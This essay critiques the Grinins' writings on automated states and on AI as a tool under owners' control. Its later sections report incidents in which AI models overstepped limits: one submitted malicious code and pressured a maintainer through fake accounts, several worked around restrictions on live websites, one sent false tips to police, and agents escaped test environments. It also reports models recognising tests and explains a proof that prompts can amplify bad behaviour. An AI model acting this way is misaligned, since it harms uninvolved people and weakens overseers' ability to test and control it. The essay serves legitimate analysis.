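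Grinin worries about the scale of errors. He cites the faulty security update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (he gives the month as June) and disrupted airports, banks and hospitals worldwide. He thinks that widespread use of socio-technical systems could make society less stable by an order of magnitude, and that governments will depend much more on programmers.

The COVID-19 article takes a more hopeful view of the long run. It predicts protests and "outsiders" who can't meet the systems' strict requirements, but also that technology and society will adapt to each other until they reach an "optimum". By the Grinins' own cybernetic reasoning, this adaptation needs feedback. A heating system corrects itself because a sensor detects that the room is too cold. In an e-state, complaints, appeals and refusals provide that feedback, and an automated state can make all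 of these harder. If it records a refusal as deviant behaviour, it will correct the citizen rather than change the rule.

Grinin wants strict rules on the use of personal data, and systems that allow for legitimate differences in behaviour, because uniform criteria would suppress individuality and unusual talent. He thinks only international agreements can fully solve the problem, and that hostility between states makes these very difficult. But a single country could guarantee every citizen an appeal to a human official, which alone would have helped many of the Australians.

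### The Cybernetic W-society

In *Sociopolitical Transformations*, Grinin, Grinin and Malkov (2023) call the society they expect at the end of this process the "Cybernetic W-society". It would be an elderly society, with differences between age groups built into its institutions, and it would rely almost entirely on smart technologies and self-regulating systems that use AI. They describe two extreme versions and expect the real course of events to fall between them.

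The bad extreme is a "new feudalism", in which a totalitarian system returns with cybernetic tools. The good extreme is a "World-Organism", in which people have highly specialised occupations but suffer no discrimination. Networks coordinate their joint action and let them practise direct democracy. Grinin, Grinin and Malkov prefer the second because it rests on cooperation instead of competition. They think a universal ideology would help people achieve it by overcoming conflicts between faiths, nations and civilisations. They also want citizens to keep their privacy, individuality and initiative.

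These wishes conflict. Both extremes could use the same sensors, databases and automatic penalties, so a citizen's freedom would depend on who chose the norms and what happened to people who rejected them. A universal ideology makes the norms harder to reject, even if its aims are kind. The name "World-Organism" is also unfortunate, because it suggests that people, like cells in a healthy body, have no right to refuse.

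## Large language models: are they tools under human control?

In the e-state that the Grinins describe, a citizen's freedom would depend heavily on who set the rules for the machines. They take a similar view of large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text that can write, hold dialogues and carry out tasks. In their September 2024 article, Grinin and colleagues argue that these models are tools and that people should fear their owners instead. The argument has four steps:

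1. No non-human intelligence is an independent actor, and none ever will be. However capable AI becomes, it will remain a tool that people create and control.
2. Those who manage a technology control it, "at least in its primary intended use".
3. The elites who hold the most powerful AI answer to nobody.
4. The danger therefore lies in these elites, and society should control them, not the technology.

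The last step calls for control of owners, meaning society's hold, through law and scrutiny, on those who build, commission and run a system.

Grinin and colleagues introduce the claim about the future with "we believe" and support it mainly by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Their claim about control is close to a tautology. At one point they write that "any technology is controlled by those who control it", which is true but doesn't show that anyone controls it. For example, a lorry whose brakes have failed still has an owner and a driver, but for a few seconds neither controls it.

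The words about "primary intended use" weaken the argument. Grinin and colleagues admit that nobody calculates a technology's other effects, giving computer games as an example. A hammer's intended use covers nearly everything it does. But an engineer may give an AI agent a one-sentence task, and the agent may then take 200 steps that nobody described. If only the task counts as the intended use, the owner's assured control does not cover those steps.

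They also don't define an "independent actor". A language model isn't one in law, because a court can't fine or imprison it. Whether it can choose a course of action its owner never wanted is a separate, more practical question.

### Hofstadter's fear

In 2023 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in an interview that AI's progress terrified him. He had expected human-like machine intelligence to be centuries away. Grinin and colleagues quote him at length and reply that his reaction "looks like technological hysteria". They argue that technologies enslave nobody and at worst force people to change their skills and way of life. In their view, talk of enslavement by AI hides the people who might actually enslave others.

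In the passages Grinin and colleagues quote, however, Hofstadter fears that humanity will become insignificant beside an intelligence it can't understand, and that AI will leave it "in the dust", an English idiom for being overtaken. He doesn't mention enslavement. They render the idiom as AI "turning it to dust", perhaps because the phrase was translated into Russian and back. AI could overtake people without being hostile or having a wicked owner. A town council that can't follow its AI adviser's reasoning may approve the budget it proposes every year, keeping its legal power but no longer having any real control over the decision. Grinin and colleagues raise a similar worry when they warn that people will stop double-checking what AI tells them.

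### Whom they accuse

Grinin and colleagues accuse governments, secret services, large companies and "globalists" of using AI to gain excessive power. In their March 2024 article, they describe a group of "super-powerful people" who want to impose their goals on humanity by handing life's most important decisions to algorithms. They also claim that the managers of a media campaign spread excitement about AI in 2023 to raise the price of technology shares.

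Some of their concerns are well founded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the details of its training data. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Grinin and colleagues point out that chip factories become far more expensive as chips become more complex, which keeps newcomers out. They also cite an American intelligence agency that put 100 million dollars into studying a cubic millimetre of brain to improve AI. This project is a poor example of intelligence agencies' secrecy, because the scientists published their map of the brain tissue for anyone to use.

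The evidence for a media campaign is much weaker. Tesla's shares rose by more than 10 percent on one day in September 2023, adding about 80 billion dollars to the company's value, after analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley linked the company to AI. This shows that investors would pay more for shares because of a story about AI, but not that anyone was coordinating such stories.

The article offers no evidence for its claims about the "globalists" and identifies no members, meetings or documents. In his 2025 chapter, Anton Grinin adds that some writers on future technology lead or serve the globalists and are working to seize power in the world, but he doesn't name the writers. The charge is too vague to check, and the word "globalists" is also common in conspiracy theories, some of them antisemitic. Grinin and colleagues don't help their case by comparing the excitement about AI to the COVID-19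 pandemic and vaccines, and by predicting years of news about "more serious side effects" without citing a source.

These accusations aren't needed to justify controlling the owners, because competition alone gives a company enough reason to release a product early and keep quiet about its faults. The accusations also encourage the mistaken assumption that powerful owners get what they want from their machines.

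### Two reports from 2026

In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a test from July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

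Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) that in one case a model sent false information about unsolved murders to a police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it.

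The Grinins could fairly point out that people set the conditions. Staff chose the tasks and gave the models access to the internet, and in the British test they also turned off the safeguards against hacking. Afterwards, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

But nobody had ordered the models to behave this way, and neither organisation stood to gain from it. Both published what had happened. The Grinins' account of the danger relies on owners with selfish or hidden aims, but the owners' aims don't explain what the models did here.

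A defender of the tool argument could reply that a boiler is still a tool even though it can explode without orders. This is reasonable, but a boiler usually explodes because a part has failed, and an engineer can fit a stronger one. Mythos 5 was working well when it chose a series of effective steps, some of them deceptive. To prevent that, an engineer has to anticipate which of many workable plans a model might choose, or block its access to anything it could damage.

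The British case also makes it harder to say who the owner is, because Anthropic built the model and a government institute ran it. When a company lets anyone download a model, as Meta does with Llama 3, thousands of people may run copies that the company can't recall. A law on owners has to specify what the developer, the operator and the user are each responsible for.

### The remedies

Most of the Grinins' proposals would restrict the technology itself, despite their slogan that society should control the technology's "customers". Grinin and colleagues reason that nobody can calculate AI's more distant consequences, so it is better to limit what AI can do. That is sensible, but it means accepting that controlling the owners isn't enough.

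The Grinins' most useful proposal is to begin with strict limits and loosen them later, since it is much harder to impose limits on AI once people are using it freely. A laboratory could first let an agent practise on copies of websites. If that went well, the agent could read live pages, but it could not send anything until months had passed without trouble. Anthropic did the reverse, withdrawing live access after the incidents. Starting with strict limits would probably have prevented them, whether or not a language model is a tool.

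They also want safety rules like those for machinery, chemicals and medicines. This would mean tests before release, limits on use and a duty to report accidents. Grinin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a first step, because in it the company promises stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but they say that serious changes in the law are needed too. Testing a model is harder than testing a chemical because a model can recognise that it is being tested. In the British replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results are difficult to interpret. Medicines are also an odd example for the Grinins to choose, since they complain in the COVID-19 article that drug companies suffer from overregulation.

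Transparent algorithms are meant to stop a chatbot's owners from slipping propaganda or advertising into its answers. Disclosing the training data, standing instructions and test results would help. An inspector could then see, for instance, that a company had told its chatbot to favour one political party. Publishing the billions of numbers inside the model wouldn't achieve this, because hardly anyone could read them.

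Breaking up monopolies would make it harder for one company to influence billions of people. But it would also give regulators more companies to watch, and competitors in a hurry may test less.

Grinin and colleagues also want limits on training data, because developers treat other people's texts, pictures and conversations as if they belonged to nobody. Later, in 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But such payments protect only writers' incomes, and a model trained on licensed books could still attack a software project.

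Grinin and colleagues make their strongest demand about mind-reading. They describe an experiment in which people lay in a brain scanner for up to 15 hours listening to podcasts, while a program learned to match their brain activity to the words. The program could then produce text that roughly matched the meaning of what a person was hearing or thinking. They say this kind of research "must be stopped", so here they are asking for a ban on a technology regardless of who owns it. The experiment needed a large scanner and a cooperative volunteer, so it was far from secret surveillance.

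Two years earlier, in the Russian version of their *Technologies* chapter, the Grinins had called AI the main challenge for humanity, though the works they cited were mostly about privacy and surveillance. In 2025 Anton Grinin went a little further and called for effective control "of AI". He also forecast that humans will have limited control over systems that regulate society. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will always be a tool under human control. Still, he refers readers to the earlier articles for a fuller analysis and doesn't withdraw their argument.

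### Who controls the regulators

Grinin and colleagues ask how anyone can limit AI without strengthening governments. Their example is a Chinese plan to outlaw models trained on data with more than 5 percent "illegal and harmful" content, which includes anything the state's internet censors block. They are equally sceptical of Western and international rules. They dismiss UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI as a declaration that nobody intends to follow, and they expect American agencies to violate the White House's 2022 principles.

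They make an exception for the European Union's AI Act, which they call an important step. Under the Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..."). In December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

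This is roughly the control over owners that the Grinins want, but it may have a gap. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). The Grinins' distrust of governments also applies to the British incident, since a public body was running the model at the time. An inspector independent of both the developer and the government tester would address part of their worry.

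### Raising a model

Grinin and colleagues also support alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend and without harming them. They explain that developers do this by strengthening wanted behaviour and weakening unwanted behaviour, which they compare to raising children.

The comparison with raising a child is fair as a rough description of training, but it undermines the argument that large language models are tools. Unlike a tool, a child will later make decisions without the parents, including some they would have forbidden. A child can also recite a rule and break it, much as Mythos 5 recognised that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway.

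They then respond to a mathematical objection. Wolf, Wies, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved under certain assumptions that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will make the bad behaviour likely. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = (1 − α) × P(good) + α × P(bad)

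Here α is the weight of the bad part. Suppose it starts at 1 in 1,000, and someone writes a prompt in which every sentence is twice as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. Each sentence doubles the odds of bad behaviour. After 10 sentences the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of it. If better training cut the starting weight to 1 in a million, the attacker would need only about 10 more sentences.

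Grinin and colleagues accept that such limits exist. They reply that other technologies sometimes fail badly too, and that safety rules make these disasters "a rare and largely tolerable phenomenon". This is a good answer when failures happen by chance, but a weaker one when an attacker can search for a prompt that works and reuse it. However, the proof concerns only the model itself, and an owner can also limit the length of prompts, block suspicious ones and restrict what the model can access. Rules that cover these defences could make their reply much stronger.

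### How much time there is

Limits that start out strict must be in place before the technology arrives, and in September 2024 the Grinins called restrictions on AI an "extremely urgent task". Yet in their March article they called general AI, which they define as AI able to do most of the tasks a human can, "still far away". They admitted that language models had brought it much closer than had recently seemed possible. They gave no date, so nobody can check the forecast exactly.

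By late 2026, AI models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their ability to do office work was less clear. Epoch AI (November 2026), a research group, reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. The Grinins' description of general AI also includes physical skills, such as taking keys out of a pocket. General AI in their sense had therefore not clearly arrived, but calling it "far away" now seemed overconfident.

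At least part of their forecast for programmers was too slow. The Russian original of the September article, published in 2023, predicted that over decades AI would make programming much easier and might reduce both demand for programmers and most programmers' pay. Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Jobs may change more slowly than the work, but students have already reacted. US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs" (Business Standard, October 2026).

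They were more clearly wrong about sales. In a note to the March article, they thought the new chatbots were unlikely to become a product with a wide range of buyers. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 100 billion dollars by July 2026.

Stargate is a more mixed case. The original plan was for Microsoft to spend 100 billion dollars on a supercomputing centre for OpenAI by 2028. Grinin and colleagues had "serious doubts" about the plan and suspected that the announcement was meant to keep share prices rising. The project didn't go ahead in that form, but in January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others announced a larger one under the same name, with plans to invest 500 billion dollars over four years. Its first site, in Texas, was running by that September.

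Grinin and colleagues' scepticism about economic growth has held up better. They rejected a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, and thought even 1 percent optimistic. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Slow growth in output doesn't give regulators more time, though, because an AI agent can cause harm on a real website long before AI has much effect on the economy.
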